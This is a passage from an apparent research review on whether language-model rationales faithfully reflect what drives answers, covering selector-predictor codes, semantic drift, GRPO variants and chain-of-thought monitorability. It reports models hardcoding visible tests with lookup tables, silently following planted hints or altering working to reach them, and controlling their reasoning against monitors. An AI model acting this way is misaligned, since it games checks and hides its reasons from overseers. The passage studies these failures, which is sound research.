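To see whether this happens in practice, Yu and colleagues trained another network to predict the label from the words the selector did not pick. If the rationale contains the real evidence, the remaining words should be less informative. Yu and colleagues also tried a selector that receives a predicted label before it picks, similar to the models in STaR and ELV that see the answer before writing a rationale. The table gives percentage accuracy on reviews of a beer's appearance, with about eight words picked from each. A classifier given the full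 text scored 87.1%.

| Selector | Accuracy from picked words | Accuracy from leftover words |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.3 | 83.1 |
| Original design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Original design, with an adversary | 82.9 | 73.2 |
| Given a predicted label | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| Given a predicted label, with an adversary | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The selector that knew the predicted label left more information behind than random picking did, yet its predictor did almost as well as a classifier with the full text. This is hard to explain unless the selector and predictor shared a code. The effect was weaker on a second task, classifying the relation between two things in a sentence, where predicting from the leftover text gave 56.6% after this selector and 64.9% after random picking.

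Their remedy is the adversary in the table, a third network that predicts the label during training from the text the selector leaves out. The selector incurs a penalty unless that text is clearly less informative than the rationale. A code made of punctuation fails this test because it leaves all the evidence in the unselected text. The remedy can't rule out a selection that contains both the evidence and a code, though, because the adversary doesn't control which of the two the predictor uses.

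Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes in another way in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. They trained a classifier to guess a model's decision from only the positions of the selected words. For Lei and colleagues' design, the classifier was right 69.1% of the time on film reviews, where chance is 50%, and 41.4% on news topics, where chance is 25%. They note that this doesn't prove the predictor used the positions. The most telling words might appear in different places in positive and negative reviews.

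Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that the selection itself can create a correlation that the original data lack, as in the example with full stops. They had a selector pick a random tenth of each beer review and trained a predictor on the fragments. It reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from such fragments, so the fragments contained little real sentiment. However, the first predictor did not generalise well to new reviews, so it may just have memorised the training set. The result is therefore weak evidence for a code, but it does show how readily a predictor finds something to use in meaningless text.

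Their remedy adds an attacker, a network that picks words to make the predictor choose a wrong label. If the predictor has learned to associate full stops with "positive", the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to treat whatever the attacker picked as uninformative. Liu and colleagues report that their method works better than other recent ones of this kind. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) lists several more remedies, such as letting the predictor use some information from the full text. It also proposes one for pretrained language models, so the problem is not limited to the small networks of 2016.

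### A sensible word that wasn't the reason

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a failure that, unlike a code made of full stops, a reader would not notice. Their invented review says "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector has learned from highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country as their reason for a verdict. In this model, "Iran" is more strongly associated with negative reviews than "disappointed", partly because people also write "not disappointed". The selector reaches a negative verdict because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the predictor.

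The predictor learns to treat that word as a sign of a negative label. In general, "disappointed" is an unreliable sign, but the selector passes it on only after classifying the text as negative, so it nearly always goes with a negative label in the selections the predictor sees. Any test that edits the rationale would find that the prediction depends on it completely, which makes the rationale causally faithful. Yet replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the text would make the prediction positive, and the rationale gives no hint of this. Because the rationale is also plausible, the reader has no reason to suspect that it lacks explanatory faithfulness.

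This case is a thought experiment, and nobody has measured how often it occurs. The adversary of Yu and colleagues might help, because "Iran" would be among the unselected words and still predict the label. But the selector would also be trained to imitate people who leave such words out, which would counteract the adversary.

Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order so that the predictor decides first, from the full text. The selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision, and a final step checks that they do. The selector can no longer cause the decision, and accuracy doesn't suffer. But "disappointed" might pass the check even if the decision came from "Iran". The method guarantees that the highlighted words support the decision, but Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that it isn't meant to show everything that went into it.

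### Training the two parts separately

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, keep the selector and the predictor but break the link between them in training. Their method, FRESH, has three steps:

- A first model learns to classify the full texts, and a scoring method such as attention or gradients rates the importance of each word to it.
- An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage, up to a fixed length.
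- A new classifier, which never sees anything else, learns to predict the label from these extracts.

The last classifier's loss doesn't reach the extractor, so training can't strengthen an accidental link between punctuation and labels. Jain and colleagues aimed instead to avoid the unstable training that comes with sampled selections.

They ran both designs on BERT, a pretrained language model from Google. The table gives each design's best F1 score, averaged over the labels and multiplied by 100. The extracts contained 10% to 30% of the text.

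| Dataset | Full text | Trained together | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 90 | 74 | 81 |
| News topics | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Results of medical trials | 73 | 53 | 68 |
| Long film reviews | 95 | 87 | 94 |
| Questions about a passage | 68 | 64 | 67 |

Separate training mostly worked better than joint training, but it was less accurate than using the full text. The drop in accuracy was small on long film reviews and large on short ones, where a 20% extract is only three or four words and the error nearly doubled. The length of the extract is also fixed in advance, however much of a given text is needed.

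The extracts were somewhat useful to people. On long film reviews, crowd workers who saw only a passage extracted by FRESH gave the right label 92% of the time, compared with 84% for a random passage. On the questions about a passage, the figures were 69% and 65%, so the extracts were hardly more useful there than random text.

FRESH removes the pressure towards a code, but traces of one remain because the last classifier can use any pattern that happens to be in the extracts. When Jacovi and Goldberg guessed FRESH's decisions from positions alone, they were right 54.2% of the time on film reviews, much closer to chance than the 69.1% for joint training. On the medical trials, however, where chance is 33.3%, they did better with FRESH (38.9%) than with joint training (33.5%).

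The first model might still rely on "Iran" while its attention falls on "disappointed". Jain and colleagues deliberately don't require the importance scores to be faithful, and they acknowledge that the method can't show why it picked a given extract or how the classifier used it.

*Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) goes further and removes the separate selector. One network predicts an answer from each sentence alone, and the system uses the most confident prediction. No part of the system reads the whole text before choosing, so the answer can't secretly come from a sentence other than the one selected. The system reached 90.1% accuracy at checking claims against Wikipedia, compared with 90.2% for BERT with the full text. On film reviews it reached only 60.6%, compared with BERT's 90.1%, because a review often contains both praise and criticism, and the verdict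 depends on weighing them.

### Messages that change their meaning

In a signalling game, a sender sees a situation and sends a message, and a receiver sees only the message and acts. Both earn a reward if the action suits the situation. The reward doesn't depend on which word stands for which situation, so if sender and receiver both swap the meanings of "archers" and "cavalry", they play as well as before, but an outsider who reads the messages will be confused.

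*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) summarises two early results with such games. In 2018, Mordatch and Abbeel found that agents that started without a language invented compositional codes out of abstract symbols. In 2020, Lazaridou and colleagues trained language models to play reference games, and the words shifted in meaning. This second process is called language drift, or semantic drift when word meanings change.

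*Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) measures semantic drift in MiniRTS, a two-player strategy game. One part of the player, the instructor, writes orders to build a certain type of unit, and another part, the executor, carries them out. The measure is the rate at which the executor built a different type of unit from the one ordered, calculated for each type and added up. A total of zero would mean that the executor always took orders literally. The total was 2.98 after the two parts trained together on one version of the game, and 1.98, about a third lower, after they trained on several tasks. The paper also proves that training on several tasks can eliminate drift in a simple signalling game.

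A plausible reason is that a private meaning that helps in one task can hurt in another. If cavalry is the stronger unit in one game, an executor can win more often by training cavalry whenever the order is "archers", but it can lose more often if it does the same in a game where archers are stronger.

This measure concerns how the receiver responds to a message, so it can rise even if the instructor's messages stay the same.

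Sullivan and Koller apply the idea of drift to current language models that write a chain of thought and are rewarded for the final answer. In one of their examples, Llama-3.2-1B, a small model trained this way on GSM8K, came to treat the price of grooming a dog as the price of the dog. They define drift as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between human text and the model's output, with the rationale and answer taken together. They prove that this divergence can grow without limit when the model is rewarded for answers, but stays below a fixed bound under supervised fine-tuning.

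The bound assumes that the rationale counts towards the loss, so it doesn't cover masked-rationale training. That training limits drift no more than a reward for answers does. Both results concern what training permits, so they don't show how much drift will occur.

They also prove that any limit on drift limits the reward a model can earn, and take this to suggest that keeping reasoning readable may reduce performance. The proof doesn't quite support that, because their definition of drift also counts changes in the answers. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model writes exactly the rationales people write but is wrong once in a thousand times. Its divergence on the answer is about 0.37. If it is wrong once in a million times, the divergence is about 1.06. The divergence grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero, even though the rationales never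 change.

Sullivan and Koller reply that if people's usual reasoning on a hard problem leads to the wrong answer, and a model keeps writing that reasoning but answers correctly, then the words no longer have the meaning for the model that they have for people. That seems right for such problems, and it also describes the stick example, where masked training makes the right answer more likely after a rationale that doesn't support it.

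### What carries over to written rationales

A selector or sender develops a code because training acts on its choice of words. Masking removes that training signal, while the marginal likelihood and outcome-only reinforcement learning provide it. A masked rationale's wording can still change through shared weights, as the filler did in Baherwani and colleagues' experiments, but the loss doesn't push it towards text that encodes the answer.

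Masking, like FRESH, does not constrain how the model uses the rationale it reads. Suppose a model's stored rationales contain "however" in 80% of the cases where it decided to speak and in 30% of the others. An answer-only loss can teach the model to decide partly on that word. The shortcut would keep working after training because the model still writes in much the same way. A reader would see a sensible argument even though the decision depended on "however". Swapping whole rationales would show only that the decision depends on the text, so a researcher would have to edit the argument and the incidental words separately.

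How much a model gains from hiding a code in its rationale also depends on what else the answer can draw on. In the design of Lei and colleagues, the rationale is the predictor's only source of information about the label. A chat model gains less from a code because its answer can use the question directly. It can no longer do so if attention from the answer to the question is blocked, as Wang and colleagues do to secure causal faithfulness. If training also affects the choice of words, the conditions are close to those in which the extractive models went wrong.

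Unlike the agents of 2018, current models start from fluent text, and developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the optimal model gives each rationale its starting probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose a garbled rationale has a starting probability of one in a million and earns a reward of 1.0, while all ordinary rationales earn 0.9. With β at 0.1, the garbled rationale's probability rises to just under three in a million. With β at 0.005, it rises to 99.8%. The penalty can therefore hold back strange text if it is strong enough, but otherwise may only delay it.

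The penalty measures how unusual a text is, so it is much weaker against a code made of ordinary words. Suppose the starting model opens its rationales with "Since" or "Because" equally often, and training leads it to use "Since" only before "contradiction" and "Because" before every other answer. Every rationale would still read as normal English, and the divergence would rise by log 2, or about 0.69. With β at 0.1, the penalty would lower the reward by 0.069, so the code would increase the total reward if it raised accuracy by more than about seven percentage points.

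Drift also depends on the task. Sullivan and Koller report more drift under reinforcement learning than under supervised fine-tuning when the starting model could not already do the task, so that training had to find new behaviour. Separate runs from the same model on the same data drifted in different ways. A second model trained on the same tasks might therefore be no better than a person at reading the first model's text.

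## Reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer

Outcome-only reinforcement learning is a standard way to train reasoning models. No grader evaluates the rationale, but the training loss still includes its tokens, which is the main difference from masking.

### What the reward does to the rationale

Let r be the reward, again one for a correct answer and zero otherwise. For a response with rationale z and answer y, the training step follows the policy gradient:

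(r − b) [∇log p(z|x) + ∇log p(y|x,z)]

The baseline b is a number, such as the average reward, that makes the estimate less noisy. Masking would drop the first term in the square brackets and keep the second.

A common version is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes several responses to each question, and GRPO subtracts their average reward, b, from each response's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. If three of four responses are correct, every token in those three gets a weight of 0.58 and every token in the wrong one gets −1.73. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), which uses GRPO with a different reward, confirms that it updates both the rationale's tokens and the answer's.

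A false step in a correct response therefore gains as much as the step that led to the answer. Averaging over many responses corrects this only to the extent that the steps affect the answer. In the earlier notation, and without the division by the standard deviation, the average push on a rationale's logit is π(z) [a(z) − m]. In the stick example, this is 0.08 for the specific rationale, as found earlier, and −0.08 for the vague one. The correct answer's logit gets a push of 0.02 after the specific rationale and 0.19 after the vague one. Masking would leave only these two pushes on the answer's logit.

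If the answer doesn't depend on the rationale, a(z) equals m for every rationale, so on average the reward makes no rationale more or less likely. Sampling noise and shared weights can still change the wording, but outcome-only reinforcement learning supports causal faithfulness only while better rationales lead to better answers.

Suppose a model can't solve a question by itself but is given a hint that is right 75% of the time. It mentions the hint in 10% of its rationales, and gives the hinted answer 90% of the time when it does and 30% of the time when it doesn't. The push towards mentioning the hint is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.675 − 0.225) = 0.04. The push towards the hinted answer after a rationale that doesn't mention the hint is 0.9 × 0.75 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.14. Training therefore mostly teaches the model to follow the hint without mentioning it. Once the model follows the hint equally often whether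 or not it mentions it, the push towards mentioning it disappears.

### Four changes to the update

Jia and colleagues studied this problem in real models by comparing ordinary GRPO with four versions that generate and reward responses in the same way but change the update.

Update Mask blocks attention from the answer to the question during the training update. The model could see the question when it wrote its answer, but it learns as if it had only the rationale. Attention returns to normal when the model writes its next responses. In CASE, Wang and colleagues also block this attention when the trained model answers.

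Blocking attention during the update makes the model's calculations differ from the ones that produced the response. Gradient Mask avoids this mismatch by leaving the calculations unchanged and stopping the gradient from passing through the attention from the answer to the question. Training can't directly strengthen that attention, but the model can still use the information the attention already carries.

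CoT Gradient lets only the rationale's positions contribute directly to changes in the weights. In one linear layer of the network, the ordinary gradient for the weights is

Σ xₜ δₜᵀ

The sum runs over all positions t, where xₜ is the layer's input at position t and δₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output there. CoT Gradient includes only the rationale's positions in the sum. The answer's loss still affects the sum, because its gradient flows back through attention to those positions and contributes to δₜ.

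This is close to the reverse of masking, as the table shows.

| Training | Loss terms that count | Positions that contribute directly to weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rationale and answer | question, rationale and answer |
| The same with the rationale masked | answer | question, rationale and answer |
| CoT Gradient | rationale and answer | rationale |

The model uses the same weights at every position, so CoT Gradient still changes how it reads questions and writes answers.

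The fourth version, FACT (Faithfulness-Adversarial CoT Training), disturbs the model's representation of the question. It works out which small change to the question's hidden states would raise the loss most, using

δ* = ε sign(∇L)

where ε sets the size of the change and L is the loss. It then computes the update with that change in place, which makes it harder for the model to rely on fine details of the question. The rationale's positions read the same disturbed states, so FACT probably also weakens the link from the question to the rationale, which a faithful model needs.

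### Arithmetic with a professor's guess

For the first task, Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-1B, a small open model from Google, on multiplication and division problems. Each problem came with the Stanford professor's guess described earlier, which was right 75% of the time, so a model that always followed the guess would score 75%. Ordinary training and most of the altered versions levelled off near that figure, so it is hard to tell from overall accuracy how the models got their answers.

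Under ordinary training, the model learned to use hints without mentioning them. It followed wrong hints more and more often, while the share of rationales containing the hint's value stayed low and unstable. All four altered updates raised that share substantially. CoT Gradient also gave much higher accuracy on questions with wrong hints than any other version, so on this task it seems to have made the model mention hints more and rely on them less.

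The experiments that changed the hint are more convincing, because a rationale can contain the hint's value without acknowledging the hint. Jia and colleagues flipped the hint's sign, doubled it or replaced it with a random number, in either the question or the rationale. As ordinary training went on, changes in the question came to matter more than changes in the rationale. With CoT Gradient, Gradient Mask and Update Mask, changes in the rationale mattered about as much or more. FACT improved on ordinary training less consistently.

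This test works only on rationales that contain the hint, and few rationales did after ordinary training, so the scores for different methods may come from different kinds of questions.

The entropy and gradient measures also favoured the altered updates, and CoT Gradient did best on the gradient ones. For FACT, however, a better Grad-DE score is not independent evidence. Jia and colleagues applied its disturbance to the question's embeddings, and for a small ε the disturbed loss is approximately

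L + ε Σ |∂L/∂e|

where the sum runs over the numbers e in those embeddings. FACT therefore trains the model to be less sensitive to the question's embeddings, which is nearly what Grad-DE measures.

### Code that passes only the visible tests

In the second task, the model gets a faulty program and a set of visible tests, and the reward depends on passing them. The model can repair the program, or it can write a lookup table that returns the expected output for each visible test and fails on any other input.

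Jia and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B on this task, and none of the altered updates stopped the cheating. With every method, the pass rate on visible tests quickly approached 100%, while the pass rate on hidden tests levelled off at about 32% and lookup tables became more common.

CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT changed what a reader could see in the rationale. In one example, the program was supposed to check whether a small grid appears inside a larger one. The prompt listed eight tests and told the model not to hardcode them, but models trained with ordinary GRPO and with each of the three methods hardcoded them anyway. The rationale from ordinary GRPO discussed only general problems, such as how the program handles an empty list. The other three rationales included the lookup table used to hardcode the tests.

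Jia and colleagues counted how many of the lookup-table solutions across the whole test set also had lookup code in the rationale. After ordinary training, almost none did. CoT Gradient, Update Mask and FACT raised the figure substantially, and CoT Gradient was the most stable. The results were similar when a language model judged whether each rationale revealed the shortcut, and almost all did under CoT Gradient. The methods ranked in the same order on the larger Gemma3-12B.

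Gradient Mask failed on this task, including on the 12-billion-parameter model. As with ordinary training, the rationales almost never revealed the lookup table. This is possibly because a pretrained model can already copy text from its prompt. Gradient Mask leaves that ability in place, and training can make copying more likely by changing other weights. But this can't be the whole explanation, because copying a professor's guess is at least as easy, and Gradient Mask worked well on that task.

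The disclosure was also limited. In the grid example, all three rationales described the lookup table as a "corrected version" of the program. A reader who knows some programming would recognize the table as a shortcut, but the rationales don't identify it as one or explain why the model used it instead of repairing the program.

CoT Gradient may have worked here by turning the rationale into a first draft of the answer. It trains the weights only through their use at the rationale's positions, so a successful response directly reinforces writing the table there, and the answer can then copy it. This is good for causal faithfulness and helps someone checking for cheating. Such a rationale would be less useful on a task where the reader can't judge the answer by inspection, because a draft of the answer doesn't include the reasons for it.

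### Hints that never appeared in training

In both of those tasks, the shortcut was available during training. For the third task, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B without hints on DAPO-Math, a set of about 17,000 math problems. They then added wrong hints to 1,000 other problems.

The experiment compared only ordinary training and CoT Gradient. Update Mask and Gradient Mask were infeasible because they need memory that grows with the square of the text's length. A question and response could run to 11,024 tokens, compared with 1,024 in the arithmetic task, so the table of attention weights could be about 116 times as large.

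The two methods produced equally accurate models when there was no hint. Both models also followed wrong hints about equally often, so CoT Gradient did not reduce reliance on hints as it had in arithmetic. But when responses followed a hint, their rationales acknowledged it less and less often under ordinary training, both on a strict measure that required explicit acknowledgement and on a looser one. Under CoT Gradient, the rate of acknowledgement stayed stable on the strict measure and levelled off at about 90% on the looser one.

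This is probably the most important of the three results, because the training data contained no hints, and ordinary training still had the side effect of making the model less likely to disclose them. Rationales that earn a reward on mathematics problems are mostly derivations, so the model may have learned to present every answer as a derivation, including those it took from a hint. The penalty for moving away from the starting model was very weak in this task (a weight of 0.001) and absent in the other two, so little stopped the rationales from changing.

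Jia and colleagues accept that their methods reveal shortcuts more reliably than they remove them. They also point out that they haven't tested larger models, long tasks in which a model acts as an agent, or subtler shortcuts.

None of the five versions removes the rationale's loss, which is the main gap for the question of masking. CoT Gradient keeps that loss and restricts which positions update the weights, and either feature could explain its success. A version with the same restriction that counted only the answer's loss would separate their effects.

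### When answer rewards make rationales easier to monitor

Other experiments have found that rewarding answers can make rationales more informative, at least at first. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with rewards only for accuracy and format. Both models could already write long chains of thought.

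Monitorability is how well an observer can tell from a model's chain of thought what influenced the model's behaviour. Here the observer was another language model, and the influences were mostly hints planted in the questions. The score is the share of influenced responses that the observer flags, multiplied by the share of other responses that it doesn't flag. If those shares are 80% and 70%, the score is 0.56. An observer that flags every response scores zero.

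The table shows the average gains from different kinds of training data on questions about science, code and general knowledge. Instruction-following tasks reward the model for meeting constraints that a program can check.

| Training data | Gain by step 300 | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four kinds | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
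| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The contrast between early and late training is probably somewhat exaggerated. The early gain is based on the best score from the first 300 steps, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. If the true score stayed constant and each of six measurements had random error with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best one would show a gain of about 0.04 on average. The later gain is measured from that peak, so the same noise makes it look too small.

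The evidence for differences between kinds of data is stronger. Training Qwen3-4B on science made its reasoning slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less so on code. Instruction-following data helped even when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other kinds of data and then for 600 steps on instruction following. The best scores were 0.639 for Qwen3-4B and 0.566 for the DeepSeek model, compared with 0.542 and 0.420 for models trained without instruction-following data. The models without it were trained for only 800 steps rather than 1,200, though, so the extra steps may explain part of the difference.

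Accuracy and monitorability rose together on some tests and moved in opposite directions on others, so a developer can't assume that a more accurate model will also reveal more of its reasoning.

Xiong and colleagues then looked for a pattern in the gains and found that monitorability tended to be higher when the model's responses were less varied. For the DeepSeek model on MedQA, the correlation between response variety and monitorability was about −0.82. This suggests that training may have narrowed the model's reasoning to a few patterns that are easy for an observer to read, without making the model reveal more about how it reaches its answers.

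Monitorability also rose as the rationale and the answer attended more to the question, and it tended to fall as the answer attended more to the rationale. Xiong and colleagues warn that this could create a false sense of monitorability. A model could describe a hint in its rationale but take its answer directly from the hint, which would be explanatory faithfulness without causal faithfulness.

To check this, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and tested whether the answer changed with it. For Qwen3-4B, scores on this test and on monitorability rose and fell together on most tasks, which is some reassurance. For the DeepSeek model, the relation was less consistent. Attention is an imperfect guide to a token's influence, so the intervention is stronger evidence than the attention scores. But changing the conclusion mainly shows that the answer follows the last few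 lines, and the model might ignore all the reasoning before them. Also, on three of the five datasets, a stronger model wrote the original chain of thought, so the test didn't use the tested model's own reasoning.

Monitorability also depended on the response length limit and the difficulty of the training problems. Xiong and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model on mathematics with different limits on response length. Average monitorability was 0.36 with a limit of 4,096 tokens and 0.29 with 8,192, although the longer limit gave slightly better accuracy. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on problems that the model had usually solved beforehand, and 0.21 after training on problems that it had usually failed. Training on the harder problems left monitorability on mathematics questions at only 0.06.

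They suggest that hard problems give too few rewards for training to settle on consistent patterns of reasoning. This is consistent with how the policy gradient works, since a group of responses that are all wrong produces no update. However, these comparisons cover one small model, and each used only 400 training steps.

Differences between the experiments could explain why these gains appear to conflict with the results on DAPO-Math, where ordinary training made rationales less open about hints. Qwen2.5-7B was an ordinary chat model, while the models of Xiong and colleagues had already learned to reason at length. The monitorability score also includes responses that a hint did not influence, whereas Jia and colleagues looked only at responses that followed a hint. A model could raise its monitorability score by making it clearer when a hint played no part, even while it acknowledged fewer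 of the hints it followed. The length of training may also matter, since the mathematics row of the table shows a decline after step 300.

### One model at four stages of training

Reinforcement learning usually comes after other training, which may already have changed how open a model's rationales are. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Dhoot compared four public versions of the open model OLMo-3, each saved after a different training stage: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimisation (DPO), and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. DPO trains a model to favour preferred responses over rejected ones.

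Dhoot planted a wrong answer as a hint in what looked like metadata attached to each of 100 questions. The models could often answer these questions correctly without the hint. Each version answered each question 20 times, and a language model judged whether the rationales that led to the planted answer hid the hint's influence.

The pretrained model followed the hint about one time in ten. It had the highest rate of concealment, mostly because it wrote long, repetitive text that never addressed the hint. After supervised fine-tuning, the model followed hints almost twice as often but concealed their influence in 43% of those cases, the lowest rate of the four. About half the time, it worked out the right answer, stated that the metadata disagreed, and then gave the metadata's answer anyway.

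After DPO, the rate of concealment rose to more than half. In about 42% of cases, the model changed a constant, dropped a minus sign or altered a step, without saying so, to make its working lead to the planted answer. Such a rationale may be causally faithful, since the answer follows from the altered working, but it hides the reason for the alteration.

Reinforcement learning then barely changed concealment. It reduced hint-following slightly, to the lowest rate of the four. When the model followed a hint, it often based its answer on another part of the metadata, such as a tag giving a success rate, without citing the planted answer.

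In this model, concealment rose before the stage that rewarded answers. That doesn't show that such rewards are harmless, because each stage also used different data and started from the model that the previous stage produced. The final model's concealment rate is also based on a small sample, because the model followed the hint in fewer than about 200 of its 2,000 responses. A smaller test on GPQA showed a similar pattern, but with more noise.

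### Hiding the rationale from graders

Developers have a practical reason not to grade the rationale. If the reward depends on its content, a model can learn to write whatever the grader scores highly. Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which training against a monitor of the reasoning made that reasoning less informative.

OpenAI set out initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026). The guidelines recommend that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI has not always met this recommendation. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed an earlier OpenAI account of training runs in which graders could see chains of thought. The reviewer mostly agreed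 with OpenAI's analysis of whether this had damaged monitorability.

Hiding the rationale from graders doesn't guarantee that the reasoning stays easy to monitor. According to *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (Financial Express, 2026), OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability for its model GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI told models to modify their reasoning in particular ways. On chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, compared with 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In some successful simulated attacks, Astra wrote no chain of thought.

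An observer has less reason to trust the reasoning a model writes if the model can control it, even though the model may not use that control to hide anything. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it tests monitorability during training and before deployment.

These reports do not establish that rewarding only the answer caused the decline. Astra may also differ from earlier models in its size, architecture, data and other aspects of its reinforcement learning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), a study at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase a model's control over its reasoning. It also found that better pretraining and some changes of architecture improve a model's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning. That improvement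 could weaken causal faithfulness whatever the reward measures, because a model that can reach the answer directly has less need of its rationale.

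## Training rationales to be faithful

Developers can also keep the rationale in the loss but change the target, so that the model learns to write rationales that match its own behaviour, whether or not a person would have written them.

### Where the target comes from

Nobody can write a faithful rationale in advance for the model to train on, because nobody knows the true basis of its answer. A word that decides one model's answer may make no difference to another's. Cheah and colleagues point out that researchers therefore can't reuse target rationales for other models, or even for the same model later in training. Researchers have to change the question, for example by deleting a word, adding a hint or asking a related question, and see what happens to the answer. They can then train the model on rationales that fit what they observed.

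This reveals only part of what the model based its answer on. Adding "secretly" to the story about Jordan shows whether that word mattered, but not what else did. A rationale can therefore meet the target and still omit every influence the researchers didn't vary.

Models' explanations are already faithful to some extent without training for faithfulness. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that explanations from 18 recent models helped other models predict how those 18 would behave, closing between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. But 5% to 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

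### Supervised training on constructed explanations

The most direct method is to construct explanations and train on them. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (December 2025) did this in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, using two sizes of Tulu-2, a now quite old model based on Llama-2. The tasks were classifying tweets as positive or negative, labeling sentence pairs from the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset (SNLI), and sorting news by topic.

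For each input x, they blanked out one word w at a time and measured how far the probability of the model's own answer ŷ fell:

I(w) = p(ŷ|x) − p(ŷ|x without w)

Each target explanation was based on the word with the largest fall, such as "hate" in the tweet "I hate waking up early". Depending on the style of explanation, the model learned to name the word, repeat the sentence with the word blanked out, or replace the word so that the answer would change ("I love waking up early"). As in the experiment by Sin and colleagues, the loss covered only the explanation.

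An explanation passes the test if the edit it describes changes the model's answer. The table shows the percentage of the 13-billion-parameter model's explanations that passed before and after training.

| Style | Tweets | Sentence pairs | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the word | 14.0 → 25.5 | 17.7 → 29.9 | 18.5 → 28.1 |
| Blank out the word | 11.0 → 20.4 | 31.7 → 30.6 | 14.9 → 26.5 |
| Replace the word | 30.3 → 59.5 | 24.3 → 19.2 | 4.9 → 41.7 |

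Across both model sizes, scores rose in 15 of 18 combinations of style and task. Label-only training on the correct answers lowered scores in 12 of 18. The drop doesn't necessarily mean the explanations got worse, because this training also raised accuracy to about 90%, and changing one word is less likely to change a confident answer.

The larger model's score of 25.5% on tweets after training is a good result, though it looks low, because the ceiling was about 30%. Only 30.4% of the model's constructed targets passed, and with two possible labels, no other choice of a single word to blank out could do better. If blanking out some word changes the answer, it brings the answer's probability below one half, and blanking out the word chosen for the target brings it at least as low. So for about 70% of the answers, blanking out any single word would not change the answer, and an explanation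 that correctly named the most influential word would still fail.

Training on explanations also changed the model's answers, even though the loss did not include them. After the larger model learned to name words in news items, its accuracy at classifying news fell from 81.5% to 59.7%, although Doi and colleagues report no significant drop. If the model also became less confident in its answers, a single edit would change them more easily, which would raise the faithfulness score without any improvement in the explanations.

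Learning to name words in tweets raised the larger model's scores by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news. The other two styles did not transfer reliably to new tasks. To check whether the model had just learned a trick for the test, Doi and colleagues looked at which words it named. It named words such as "not" and "hate" on tweets, and "Iraq" and "Google" on news. They suggest that the model learned a general ability, but a model that picked whichever word is most typical of its answer would name much the same words without being able to identify what had influenced it.

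### Rewarding a mention exactly when it mattered

Cheah and colleagues (July 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning. They inserted a random word or someone's opinion into each question and checked whether this changed the model's answer. The model then explained its answer to the altered question. It earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned an insertion that had changed its answer or omitted an insertion that had not. The update covered only the explanation, which came after the answer.

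In one example, Qwen3-8B has to decide whether a cyclist riding down the road is fixing his bike. It answers "no", but switches to "maybe" when told that a colleague said so. The table shows the four possible cases. The last column gives the weight of each explanation in GRPO if 4 of the 16 explanations sampled for a question mention the colleague.

| Did the opinion change the answer? | Does the explanation mention the colleague? | Reward | Weight in the update |
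|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, from "no" to "maybe" | yes | 1 | +1.73 |
| Yes, from "no" to "maybe" | no | 0 | −0.58 |
| No, still "no" | yes | 0 | −1.73 |
| No, still "no" | no | 1 | +0.58 |

The insertion had changed the answer in half of the training items, so a model that always or never mentioned it would score 0.5 on average.

The next table gives the correlation between influence and mention on familiar tasks (e-SNLI and a set of questions about social situations) and new ones (ComVE and StrategyQA). If half of the explanations mention the insertion, a correlation of 0.664 means that influence and mention agree in 83% of cases.

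| Model and insertion | Familiar tasks, before | Familiar tasks, after | New tasks, before | New tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Llama, opinion | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Qwen, opinion | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

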